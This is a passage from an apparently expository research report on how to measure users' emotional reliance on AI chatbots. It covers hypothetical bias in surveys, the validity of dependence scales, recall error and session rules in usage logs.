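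The team argued here, before applying the same argument to AI, that changes between surveys are more trustworthy than levels. That is true only if the bias stays the same, and in their own data the hypothetical price of social media rose by 57% while the real price of Facebook fell by 22%. People may have come to value other social networks more, and chance could account for much of the difference, so the data neither refute nor support the argument.

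Hypothetical answers may do better at ranking things. In another part of the study, people repeatedly picked the best and worst of several losses, such as going without online maps or earning $500 less for a year. The values the team derived from these choices had a correlation of 0.91 with those from the yes-or-no offers. Search engines and email ranked near the top by both methods, and music and messaging much lower. Both sets of answers were hypothetical, however, so their agreement does not show that either predicts behaviour.

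### Health choices and intentions

Before a clinic offers a new test or vaccine, health researchers often run a choice experiment to forecast how many people will use it. Participants choose between imaginary versions of the service or decline them all. Quaife and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, searched for studies that had compared such forecasts with real choices. They found only eight, six of which had enough data to pool.

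The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who took up the service (the pooled sensitivity), but only 34% of those who declined it (the pooled specificity). They had predicted that the remaining two thirds or so of those who declined would take it up.

These errors distort forecasts more when the behaviour is rare. If 50 people in 100 would really use a service, an experiment with these error rates predicts uptake for 44 of them and for 33 of the 50 who would decline, so it forecasts 77 users instead of 50. If only 10 in 100 would use it, the experiment correctly identifies about 9 of them but wrongly adds 59 others, so only 13% of the 68 predicted users would really use the service.

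Emotional reliance is much closer to the second case. If a survey question about losing a chatbot had similar error rates, most of the people it identified as likely to suffer would cope well. The error rates may differ, since taking up a health service is different from missing a chatbot. But the same arithmetic applies to any rare outcome, so a question can detect nearly every reliant person and still give a very poor estimate of how many there are.

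A later test was more encouraging. In *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?*, De Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2020) gave people a choice experiment about flu vaccination and then checked whether they got vaccinated. The best models, which allowed for differences in what people wanted and how consistently they answered, correctly predicted 91% of the choices of the 377 people analysed. Flu vaccination may be unusually easy to predict, because it happens every year and people can answer by remembering what they did last time.

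Psychologists have studied a related gap, between what people intend and what they do. People with stronger intentions act on them more often, but an old habit could explain both the intention and the action. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, avoided this problem by pooling 47 experimental tests in which researchers changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, shifting intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect, shifted behaviour by only 0.36.

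The dependence that a researcher wants to measure can itself make hypothetical answers poor forecasts. Someone who answers a question about giving up a chatbot is partly reporting an intention, and people who are dependent often fail to act on their intentions. According to *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment using real-world behavioral data*, the theory of planned behaviour, a standard theory in psychology, implies that intentions predict behaviour less well when people have little control over the behaviour or when acting carries a high personal risk. The version of Daniel who has resolved to ring his sister could sincerely say that he would take $10 to stay away from the chatbot for a week, and still return on the second evening.

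### Purchase tasks

Addiction research offers the strongest support for hypothetical questions. In a purchase task, researchers ask people to imagine an ordinary evening and say how many drinks they would buy if each one were free, then if each cost 50 cents, $1, $2 and so on. They ask smokers about a day's cigarettes instead. From the answers, researchers plot a demand curve for each person, which shows how much the person would consume for free, how fast consumption drops as the price rises, and the price at which the person would stop buying.

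Amlung and colleagues (2012), in *Is Talk "Cheap"?*, tested whether answers to hypothetical purchase tasks match real choices. Forty-one heavy drinkers completed purchase tasks for hypothetical and real alcohol, and could then drink in the laboratory. Their answers to the two tasks corresponded closely, and the number of drinks they had said they would take correlated at 0.87 with the number they drank. This correlation shows that those who predicted more also drank more, but it would be just as high if everyone had drunk half of what they predicted. Still, few hypothetical measures predict individual behavior this well.

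A purchase task for chatbots could distinguish kinds of use that look the same when measured by a single price. For example, a researcher could ask Marta and Daniel how many ten-minute sessions a week they would buy from their current chatbot at different prices, assuming that competing products don't change.

| Price of a session | Marta | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 40 | 2 |
| $0.50 | 40 | 2 |
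| $1 | 5 | 2 |
| $5 | 0 | 2 |
| $10 | 0 | 1 |
| $20 | 0 | 0 |

Marta uses the AI twenty times as much as Daniel when it is free, but she switches to a competitor once the price reaches a few dollars. Daniel keeps his two sessions until the price reaches $10. An addiction researcher would read his demand curve as a sign of stronger attachment to a smaller amount. But the curve, like a single price, would depend partly on income and would not distinguish wanting the sessions from being unable to do without them.

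The good results for alcohol may not carry over to chatbots, either. Heavy drinkers have bought drinks at many prices and know roughly how many they want. Chatbot users typically pay a monthly fee or nothing, so a price per session would be new to most of them, and they would have to guess. The task would be more natural for users of a companion app that sells messages in bundles.

### How a question about reliance compares

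These results suggest that people predict their choices best when they have made the same choice before, when the occasion is close and easy to picture, and when no answer makes them look bad. A question about having a drink this evening meets these conditions reasonably well, at least for someone who isn't ashamed of their drinking. A question about donating to sick children doesn't meet the last condition, and Lee's participants overstated their generosity by a factor of two.

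Daniel knows exactly what it is like to talk to his chatbot after seeing his mother, but not what it is like to go a month without it. A user who has been through a long outage, or has given the chatbot up for Lent, could draw on that experience when answering. Researchers could ask about such experiences and check whether people who have had them answer differently, which would at least show how much people who haven't are guessing.

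Respondents can also misjudge an offer that starts tomorrow morning, even though that is soon enough to picture. People turn to a chatbot for comfort when they are upset, but they may be calm when they fill in a questionnaire, and probably tomorrow morning too. Someone who answers while calm has to imagine both being upset and not having the chatbot. If they imagine only not having the chatbot, they will ask for too little to give it up.

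It is hard to predict whether people will understate or exaggerate their reliance. Some are embarrassed to depend on a computer program for company, and would name a low price for giving it up or say that they wouldn't miss it. Others may have reason to exaggerate because they are proud of the relationship or worried that a company will take their companion away. An anonymous survey reduces understatement more than exaggeration. Protest answers also push prices up, and a secret wish to stop pushes them down.

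For these reasons, nobody can infer the direction of the bias for emotional reliance, let alone its size, from studies of consumer goods. Lee's experiments are the closest comparison because social media are free, habitual and used partly for company. The experiments suggest that hypothetical prices are too low. But Facebook connects people who know each other, and a user who leaves it for a week can still phone them. Two experiments on social media are weak evidence for correcting what people say about a chatbot.

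### Warning people and asking how sure they are

Researchers have several ways to reduce hypothetical bias. The least expensive is a short script called cheap talk. Before people answer, researchers use it to tell them that respondents in earlier studies chose differently when the choice was real, and to ask them to answer as if it were real now. According to Crane, cheap talk cut the bias by 41% in Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis.

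Early scripts told people which way the bias ran and how large it was, and respondents may have adjusted their answers to please the researcher. Lee therefore told them only that hypothetical and real answers had differed. Only this neutral wording would be honest in a chatbot survey, because researchers don't know which way the bias runs there.

Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that cheap talk helped more when the actual bias was large, and when researchers combined it with other remedies or with a reminder about budgets and substitutes. If cheap talk makes no difference in a study, there may therefore have been little bias to remove. In a survey about chatbots, a useful reminder might ask respondents to think of the last time they felt low and opened the app, and then of what else they could have done. This would help people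 who are calm when they take the survey consider how they act when they feel low, but it could also lead them to answer as if they felt that way every evening.

In a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks how sure the person is of their answer, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 10, and counts a yes only if the person was nearly certain. Crane reports that this method reduces the bias by 99% on average across studies, but the reduction in any one survey may differ. Much depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses. If 60 people in 100 say they would buy something and 30 really would, some cut-off will leave about 30 firm yeses, but only real purchases can show whether that cut-off is 7 or 9.

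If a survey asks people whether they would give up a chatbot for a given amount of money, treating unsure acceptances as refusals would raise the estimated price. This would make the estimate more accurate if people accept hypothetical offers too easily, as they seemed to with Facebook, but less accurate if they don't. Even without this correction, researchers could report sure and unsure respondents separately, because someone who is completely sure they would be distressed gives stronger evidence than someone who rates their certainty at 5 out of 10.

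Together, the remedies have a visible effect. In the collection that Atozou and colleagues analysed, comparisons that used some remedy had a mean ratio of 1.42 and a median of 1.08, while those that used none had a mean of 2.52 and a median of 1.58. The studies with remedies tend to be more recent, so better design in other respects may account for part of the improvement.

### Rewarding honest answers

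Unlike a warning, the Bayesian Truth Serum gives people a reason to make an effort. This method, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, pays people for answers that are likely to be honest, even though the researcher cannot check any of them. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

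An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the share of respondents who gave it and the average share they predicted. Suppose that 50% of respondents say they would give up Facebook for $10, and the average prediction was 40%. The score for yes is ln(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. The score for no is ln(0.50/0.60), or about −0.18, because 50% said no and the average prediction was 60%. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions, which encourages them to predict carefully.

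Honesty is the best strategy under this scoring because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who would really say yes tends to expect more yeses than someone who would say no. She therefore expects the crowd as a whole to underestimate how common yes is, which makes yes her best bet for an answer that turns out more common than predicted. This reasoning assumes that everyone else answers honestly too. Respondents must also trust the scoring, since very few of them will work through the logic.

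Lee tested the truth serum and cheap talk separately and together, and compared the resulting answers with real choices. In the truth serum groups, the top 5% of scorers won $20.

| Group | Would donate $5 | Median price for a week without Facebook | Median price for a week without Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 61.3% | $4.94 | $3.80 |
| Truth serum | 45.3% | $5.03 | $4.84 |
| Cheap talk | 47.9% | $10.64 | $10.45 |
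| Both together | 29.5% | $11.58 | $9.61 |
| Real choice | 29.7% | $15.61 | $12.95 |

Combining the truth serum with cheap talk matched real donations almost exactly, which neither remedy did alone. For social media, the truth serum had almost no effect, and most of the improvement came from cheap talk. Lee's explanation is that payment discourages lying and carelessness but cannot correct an answer that people sincerely believe. Someone who sincerely thinks they could easily live without Facebook needs a reason to picture the week without it more carefully. A chatbot user who underestimates their own reliance would be in the same position.

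The truth serum might help when people are embarrassed to answer honestly. If most people assume that hardly anyone confides in a chatbot, an honest yes will be more common than they predict and will score well. But the money has to outweigh the embarrassment, and a one-in-twenty chance of $20 may not. In an earlier Chinese experiment that Lee describes, 79% of people said they would donate money for disaster relief tents when the question was hypothetical, but only 48% donated when it was real. With either cheap talk or the truth serum, 77% said they would donate.

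### Making the choice real

Researchers can also give people a reason to think that their answers will have consequences. In the weakest version, they tell respondents that honest answers matter and that somebody will use them. Crane reports that this approach reduced bias by 95%. A company deciding whether to retire an old chatbot could truthfully tell users that their answers would affect the decision. But users who loved the chatbot would then have a strong reason to exaggerate, so they might take the survey seriously and still answer inaccurately.

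The evidence is more convincing when researchers carry out some of the choices. To get an exact price from each person, they can use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which relies on a random draw like the one in Karim's bidding for AI models. Suppose Daniel would need at least $40 to go a week without his chatbot. He names a price, and the researcher draws a random offer between $0 and $100. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he gives up the chatbot for the week and receives that amount. If it is lower, he keeps the chatbot and gets nothing.

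A user who values the chatbot at $40 does best by naming that amount. If he says $60, hoping for more money, and the draw is $50, he keeps the chatbot and misses a deal that would have left him $10 better off. If he says $20 and the draw is $30, he must give it up for $10 less than it is worth to him.

The incentive is weaker than it sounds, though. If every offer from $0 to $100 is equally likely, overstating his price by $20 costs Daniel an average of $2. If the researcher carries out only one choice in 200, as Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers did with their yes-or-no offers, the expected cost falls to one cent. Such small sums can't be why people answer differently. More likely, the chance of having to go through with it makes them think about what the week would be like. Lee's threefold gap appeared when that chance was only one in a hundred.

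Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers also used the procedure for Facebook, and the prices did not differ significantly from those they got with real yes-or-no offers. After pilot tests, Lee preferred yes-or-no offers because they seemed to produce more reasonable answers online, where nobody is there to explain the rules.

Real offers can also bias the price, because someone has to check that people do what they are paid to do. Lee's participants had to give the address of their Facebook page, deactivate the account and let the experimenter keep checking it. Many disliked this, and one wrote that no sum would be enough. To estimate how much the monitoring added to the price, Lee asked a new group to answer hypothetically, with both cheap talk and the truth serum, while imagining the same checks. Their median price was $15.00, compared with $11.58 for a group that had not imagined the checks and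 $15.61 for the real offer. This suggests that about $3.50 of the real price was compensation for the monitoring. When Lee described the checks again in every question, the price rose to $20.49.

Imagining the checks raised the price for Instagram only from $9.61 to $10.22, which may have been chance. Lee suspects that people skimmed the instructions, which mentioned Facebook first and put Instagram in brackets.

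Monitoring could distort prices much more for chatbots than for Facebook. A Facebook page is at least partly public, but a chatbot account may hold the most private things a person has ever written. If Daniel refused $100 because he didn't want a stranger checking his account, the researcher would record a high price and might mistake it for reliance. She could avoid reading his messages by having the company confirm only whether he had logged in, or by using an app on his phone that blocks the service without recording messages. Neither method would stop him from opening a second account or borrowing a laptop. She would also need to ask everyone who refused why they refused.

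## Questionnaires about dependence and recalled use

Someone who refuses $100 to stay away from a chatbot has shown that it matters to them, but not why. Questionnaires about dependence ask about the reasons more directly. Users rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot", and researchers average each person's ratings. Many of these surveys also ask people how much they use the chatbot. Both kinds of answer rely on memory and self-judgment, but they contain different errors.

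### Where the scales come from

Most of the statements in these questionnaires were written before the chatbots existed. One set comes from the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale, which Sirvent-Ruiz and four co-authors (2022) published for people who depend unhealthily on someone close to them, such as a partner. They consider some dependence on others normal and call it pathological only when it causes excessive suffering. They tested the scale on 762 people: 212 who were emotionally dependent, 272 who had an addiction but were not emotionally dependent, and 278 from the general population.

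The original questionnaire has two parts. Submission covers giving way to the other person, and Craving covers an urgent need for them and disturbed states of mind. Researchers who study chatbots have tended to keep only Craving. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five craving statements to ChatGPT users in a four-week trial, replacing the loved one with "the chatbot". *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (2026) describes a similar adaptation for adolescents, in which the researchers also reworded statements that still sounded romantic.

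The second set treats chatbot use more like gambling or gaming. Yu, Chen and Yang published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024, and Fang and colleagues used it in the same trial. Its 11 statements cover preoccupation, loss of control, discomfort without access and interference with daily life. The original had four answer options, but *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026) used five, so average scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

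### Feelings, behaviour and imagined loss

The two sets differ most in how much they cover behaviour. The table sorts the statements that Fang and colleagues used.

| Subject of the statement | Emotional dependence (5 statements) | Problematic use (11 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings and thoughts | Unbearable emptiness when the chatbot becomes distant; needing it more than others need theirs; always needing it to be available; thinking oneself emotionally dependent | Thoughts of the chatbot that linger; loss of interest in other activities |
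| Past behaviour and its results | None | Opening it without meaning to; spending more and more time on it; failing to cut down; procrastinating; giving it excessive time despite problems; losing sleep; hiding how much one uses it; turning to it for relief from helplessness or anxiety |
| Being without it | Being unable to bear losing access | Anxiety or irritability when unable to get access |

None of the five emotional dependence statements describes anything the person has done, so no record of behaviour could directly confirm or contradict the answers. The problematic use scale has eight statements about behaviour. A log could show whether someone is spending more and more time on the chatbot, but not whether they meant to open it.

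The statement about being unable to bear a loss is hypothetical and has the same weaknesses as other hypothetical questions. The one about anxiety without access is harder to classify. Users who have been through a long outage can answer it from memory, while others have to guess, but both kinds of answer are recorded the same way.

Changing "my partner" to "the chatbot" can also change what a statement means. People are familiar with a partner growing distant. A chatbot might seem colder after an update, but many users will never have noticed this and must decide what the statement could mean. "I always need the chatbot to be available" would suggest devotion if it were about a person, but Marta, the translator who sends two hundred messages a day, could strongly agree because she has deadlines, while Daniel, who needs his chatbot only after visiting his mother, might disagree.

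Small differences in wording matter. Fang and colleagues asked people whether they needed the chatbot more than others need theirs. Milton and colleagues' version ends at "more than others", so a respondent could take it to mean needing chatbots more than other people do, or more than they need other people. Agreement in the second sense would be much more worrying.

### What the average hides

Only some of the 11 problematic use statements are about dependence rather than heavy or emotional use. The clearest are those about failing to cut down and feeling anxious when unable to access the chatbot. People who spend more time on the chatbot or turn to it for relief may be glad to use it that way.

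Averaging the answers can therefore put people in the wrong order. Suppose each of the 11 answers runs from 1 to 5, and one user gives a 5 to both failing to cut down and anxiety without access, but a 1 to everything else. Their average is 19/11, or about 1.7. Another user gives a 4 to lingering thoughts, opening the chatbot on impulse, spending more time and seeking relief, and a 1 to the rest. This user averages 23/11, or about 2.1, and looks more dependent than the first, who tried to cut down and couldn't.

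Scores also bunch near the bottom. After one week in the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible score. A group's average could rise by a tenth of a point because everyone became slightly more attached or because a few people became very distressed. Researchers who want to find dependent people should report both the averages and how many people gave high answers to the statements about failed control and distress.

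### How researchers have tested the scales

The tests of these scales mostly show that the statements are clear and that people answer them consistently. In the study of adolescents, five experts judged whether each reworded statement was relevant and understandable, and at least four approved each one. This is a sensible check on wording, but it doesn't measure how the adolescents behave or feel when they can't reach an AI.

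Tiring and İslamoğlu gave their Turkish version to 301 adults. Its internal consistency was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. Tiring and İslamoğlu also tested whether a single underlying trait could explain the answers, and the fit was poor. One common index of fit was 0.82, when researchers usually want at least 0.90, and another, for which lower is better, was 0.18, when they usually want 0.08 or less. The two still concluded that the scale was valid. A simpler reading is that the 11 statements measure several related things, as the mixture in the table would suggest.

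To test criterion validity, Tiring and İslamoğlu compared the scores with those from a five-item questionnaire on AI dependence and found that the two correlated. But criterion validity requires an independent outcome, and a second questionnaire isn't one, because people who readily agree with gloomy statements about themselves will score high on both.

The original Affective Dependence Scale has better support because Sirvent-Ruiz and co-authors included people already known to be emotionally dependent. But those people depended on other people, and the researchers tested both parts of the scale, so half of it, reworded for software, may not work as well.

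### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues most directly compare these scales with how users describe themselves. They recruited their 290 young adults between June and August 2025, through Prolific and an internal newsletter for interns. The table compares responses to statements from several scales, including the two above, between the 74 who somewhat or strongly agreed that they were dependent and the other 216.

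| Statement | Answer range | Median of the 74 | Median of the 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |
| Always needing chatbots to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Relying too much on chatbots | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| Being emotionally dependent on them | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
| Having tried and failed to cut down | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |

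The 74 people mostly disagreed with these statements, except for absorption. Still, their answers to the first five statements correlated between 0.39 and 0.50 with how dependent they said they were. So the scales ranked people roughly as expected, but hardly any of them scored high enough to look dependent.

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match young people's experience and that researchers should rebuild them around that experience. Several participants felt less skilled or less confident than before. One programmer, for instance, wrote less code and reviewed more of it. It is fair to criticize the existing scales for barely covering the loss of skills if the aim is to measure every kind of dependence on AI.

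The third row of the table suggests a different explanation. Most of the people who called themselves dependent denied relying *too much* on chatbots, so they may have meant something like depending on a car. The questionnaire may have encouraged this reading, because Milton and colleagues asked about dependent behaviour using the example of people who depend on glasses to see. They did this to avoid implying that dependence is always bad, which is good practice, but people who wear glasses aren't usually distressed about needing them.

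On this reading, the scales correctly classified most of the 74 as not emotionally dependent. Only five of them used AI for companionship, so the study can't show whether the scales would miss someone like Daniel. It does show that a single question about being dependent and a symptom scale would produce very different prevalence estimates from the same sample.

The 74 also reported using chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, while typical session length was the same in both groups. Milton and colleagues note that laws in some American states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours, and suggest that frequency may deserve attention too. But their sample is a poor test of rules for companion apps, and without logs they cannot rule out that people who think of themselves as dependent simply remember using chatbots more often.

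### Borrowing from addiction

Researchers have long disagreed about whether symptoms of drug addiction are a suitable model for questions like these. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg reportedly coined "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995 as a joke, posting mock diagnostic criteria to a psychology bulletin board. Other researchers later studied internet addiction seriously, and some now apply definitions from that work to AI.

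*Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* acknowledges that no agreed definition of dependence on generative AI exists, and builds a provisional one from work on internet and phone addiction. That work defines internet addiction as being unable to control the impulse to go online, in a way that disrupts the person's life. This is a reasonable place to start because loss of control and disruption are also central to dependence as defined here, and familiar criteria make it easier to compare chatbots with phones or games.

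Other addiction criteria fit chatbot use poorly. Needing more of a drug to get the same effect is a sign of addiction, but people also spend more time on any new tool as they discover what it can do. A user may intend to turn to a chatbot when anxious, and counting that as a symptom makes emotional use itself look like an illness. Milton and colleagues warn that borrowing addiction criteria may lead to ordinary use being labelled a disorder, citing Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), who question the idea of ChatGPT addiction in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*.

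Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) made the objection through satire in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They adapted four published scales of Facebook and social media use by replacing mentions of the platforms with "spending time with friends". This produced 37 statements, including "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". They gave the questionnaire to 807 people, mostly in Britain, and followed the usual procedure for showing that a scale works.

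The questionnaire on addiction to friends passed most of the usual tests. When 313 people answered it again about four weeks later, their new scores correlated with their first ones at 0.72 to 0.86. High scorers spent more time with friends and reported more of certain kinds of risk-taking. A scoring rule common in research on social media addiction classified 558 of the 807 respondents (69%) as addicted to their friends.

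People count as addicted under the rule if they answer "neither agree nor disagree" or higher to more than half of the statements. A stricter rule requires this for every statement, and only five people (0.62%) met it. Even under the stricter rule, someone who answered "neither agree nor disagree" to every statement would count as addicted. Neither cut-off is based on evidence about who is ill.

Satchell and colleagues show that consistent answers, plausible correlations and a cut-off are not enough to establish an addiction. This doesn't rule out dependence on social media or a chatbot. Their data suggest that requiring evidence of disruption would help. People agreed on average with statements about thinking of their friends and wanting to see them (3.34 out of 5), but disagreed with statements that friends disrupted their sleep, work or family life (2.37). Such a requirement would probably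 have excluded most of the 69%.

In *Facebook Addiction*, Andreassen and Pallesen (2013) defended a Facebook scale, which Satchell and colleagues later reworded, against a critique by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. They wrote that his critique rested mainly on the idea that "Facebook" was too narrow a concept. That dispute is about which websites to include, so their reply does not answer the later objection that ordinary sociability would also count as addiction. A better defence would be to test people with a known disorder, as Sirvent-Ruiz and co-authors did for human relationships.

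Ali et al. (2025) consider the symptoms in the addiction model too crude to describe the relationship between people and language models, so they developed a 12-item questionnaire from their own theory. Their scale avoids treating every sign of enthusiasm as withdrawal or craving, but it too needs testing against what happens to people without the chatbot.

### Remembering how much

People may find it hard to say how many minutes they spend with a chatbot, even though the question looks simpler than whether they crave it, because they don't keep a running total. Daniel can probably count his two weekly sessions. Marta opens her chatbot dozens of times a day on two devices, so she would have to picture a typical day and multiply. If she pictures the day before a deadline, her estimate will be much too high.

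In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, Parry and colleagues (2021) collected 106 comparisons of self-reported and logged use. The amounts people recalled correlated at only 0.38 with the logged amounts and were rarely accurate. Scores on scales of problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at about 0.25.

Recalled hours and actual hours are supposed to measure the same thing, so the 0.38 means that recalled hours are a poor substitute for actual ones. The 0.25 is not necessarily a fault, because a good dependence scale should give a low score to a contented heavy user and a high score to someone who uses the chatbot little but can't stop. It does mean that a high score on such a scale is not good evidence of long hours.

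McKinley and colleagues made a similar comparison for AI, described in Dolan (2025), *Most people rarely use AI*. They obtained up to 90 days of web browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. Visits to AI sites made up 1% of the students' browsing and 0.44% of the public's. They also asked the public sample how often they used AI, and the answers correlated only moderately with the browsing records.

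Faulty memory may not explain all of that disagreement. The records covered only the Chrome browser and left out mobile apps. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night, but only on her phone, could report her use accurately and still appear to exaggerate. Visit counts also don't measure time spent, because a long conversation can take place on a single page. Most participants hardly used AI, and among the students, a small number accounted for most of the visits. How accurately a few heavy users remember their use can therefore have a large effect on the correlation.

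### What poor recall does to a result

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether lonelier people use chatbots more, and that the true correlation between real use and loneliness is 0.5. She has no logs, so she asks people to recall their use. If their errors are random, meaning unrelated both to how much they really use the chatbot and to how lonely they are, the correlation she can expect to find is

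r(recalled use, loneliness) = r(recalled use, real use) × r(real use, loneliness) = 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19

Relying on recalled use makes a strong relationship look weak. Real use would account for 25% of the variation in loneliness, but recalled use accounts for less than 4%. Because the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.19, the researcher would also need about 215 participants instead of about 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level.

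If errors were always random, this would be a manageable problem. She could recruit more people, and divide 0.19 by 0.38 to recover the true figure. But a lonely person filling in the survey on a bad evening may remember other bad evenings, with the chatbot in each of them, and overestimate. Another may feel ashamed of having nobody else to talk to, and report less than the truth. When errors depend on loneliness or mood, the calculation has a second part:

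r(recalled use, loneliness) = 0.38 × r(real use, loneliness) + 0.925 × r(error, loneliness)

Here the error is the part of recalled use that real use does not explain, and 0.925 is the square root of 1 − 0.38². Because recall is so inaccurate, the error has a larger weight than real use.

| True correlation of use with loneliness | Correlation of error with loneliness | Correlation the researcher finds |
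|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.09 |

The first two rows look identical to the researcher, but lonely people use chatbots much more in one, while in the other they use them no more than anyone else and slightly overestimate their use. If she divided by 0.38 in the second case, she would report a correlation of about 0.5 where none exists. In the last two rows, lonely people underestimate their use, and a strong relationship disappears or even changes direction. A larger sample would not correct these errors and would make her more confident of the wrong figure.

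Dependence scales can mislead in a similar way even when respondents remember accurately. People who often feel anxious are more likely to agree with the statement "I turn to the chatbot to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety." If a study finds that anxious people score higher on problematic use, part of the correlation may arise because the anxiety and problematic-use questionnaires both ask about anxiety. Researchers can check this by recalculating the correlation without that statement.

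### What only the user can report

Despite these problems, researchers can't replace questionnaires with better records of use. Suppose two people each talk to a companion app from eleven until midnight every night. One looks forward to it, while the other promised herself she would stop and feels sick when she opens the app. Their logs could be identical, but only the second person's use is unwanted. Unless she tells the chatbot that, researchers have to ask her to find out.

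Two people could send a chatbot the same message at the same hour but differ in how much they feel they need it. One participant in the study by Milton and colleagues used AI for support "when no humans are available", while another felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when they had a strong emotion such as anxiety. The second participant may be losing the ability to calm down alone, or at least believes so.

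The words of a conversation can also fail to show what it means to the user. If Daniel asks his chatbot how to get soup stains out of a cardigan, a stranger reading the log would classify it as a laundry question. But Daniel knows that the cardigan is his mother's and that he is writing because he can't face the drive home yet.

People can be wrong about all this, and some will lie. The statement about hiding one's use from family may miss people who also hide it from researchers. But people are more likely to answer accurately about specific events than about their general character. "Have you tried to cut down since the summer, and what happened?" is easier to answer, and to check, than "I am dependent on the chatbot". Similarly, someone can describe what they did during last Tuesday's outage better than they can rate how distressed they usually feel without access. Memories of the outage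 will still fade, which is one reason to question people sooner.

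## Reading reliance from usage logs

A usage log doesn't depend on anyone's memory. When Daniel opens his chatbot after seeing his mother, the company's servers record the account, the time and each message, whether or not he would mention it in a survey. But the log doesn't record reliance directly. To conclude that, say, 0.2% of users rely emotionally on the chatbot, an analyst has to group messages into sessions, measure something about them, label the conversations, choose a threshold and count the users above it, and the choices made at each step can change the result.

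### From events to sessions

A raw usage log is a list of events, each with a time and an account. Accounts don't match people exactly, since a couple may share one and one person may have two. Message logs also don't record reading, so if someone spends twenty minutes rereading last week's replies, the log shows no activity.

The analyst then has to decide where one session ends and the next begins. Suppose Daniel sends six messages in the same conversation one Tuesday, at 17:40, 17:41, 17:43, 17:49, 18:12 and 21:30.

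| Rule | Sessions | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| New session after 10 minutes of silence | 3 | 9 minutes |
| New session after 30 minutes of silence | 2 | 32 minutes |
| One session per conversation | 1 | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| No sessions; count a gap of up to a minute in full, and 15 seconds for every other message | – | 2 minutes 15 seconds |

The last rule comes from Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They needed one measure of time for both typed and spoken conversations in the four-week trial that Fang and colleagues also describe. When they tested the rule on voice recordings of known length, its estimates roughly tracked the true durations but tended to be too low. The rule is probably less accurate for typed messages, because it leaves out most of the time spent composing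 long ones.

Treating each conversation as one continuous session can greatly overstate how long people spend using a chatbot. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people and found that conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average but contained an average of only six turns, each consisting of a user message and the reply. People were evidently returning to old conversations, sometimes weeks later. An analyst who mistook the 16.6 hours for continuous use would see a severe problem in people who had sent about six messages.

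### Hours of the day and returns after a gap

Late-night use looks like a promising sign of reliance, because people who can't sleep may have nobody else to talk to. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which has unusually good data on timing, analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the main subject of about one conversation in ten overall, but of about one in eight around 5 and 6 am. Work questions peaked mid-morning.

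These figures are shares of each hour's conversations, so the share for health can rise before dawn simply because hardly anyone is asking about work. The rise therefore doesn't show that more people are lying awake with their worries, and someone asking at that hour may be a nurse at the end of a night shift. The Rutgers team did use each person's local time, whereas a log kept in a single time zone could put a Californian's lunch break in the evening.

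A return after a gap is just as ambiguous. Someone who stops for three weeks and then uses the chatbot every day may have tried to quit and failed, or may have been on holiday. In the Rutgers data, questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break, so many students' logs must show a pause and a return unrelated to any attempt to quit.

Analysts can also check how soon people return to the chatbot after a conversation in which they sounded upset. But the log contains only the distress that people typed into the chatbot. If someone has a terrible day and calls their sister instead, the log doesn't show it. A study that relied on the log alone would find that this person turned to the chatbot on every bad day in the data, because the other bad days would be missing.

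### OpenAI's EmoClassifiers

Times and durations don't record emotional content, so the analyst also needs to know what people talked about. Phang and colleagues built EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 conversation classifiers. Each classifier uses a language model to answer one question about a conversation or part of it.

| Level | What the model reads | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Broad (5) | The whole conversation | Loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem, potential dependence |
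| Narrow (12) | The user's messages | Includes seeking support, affectionate language, preferring the chatbot to people, distress when it is unavailable |
| Narrow (6) | The chatbot's messages | Includes pet names, claims of sentience, demands on the user |
| Narrow (2) | A message and its reply | Relationship titles, questions about private matters |

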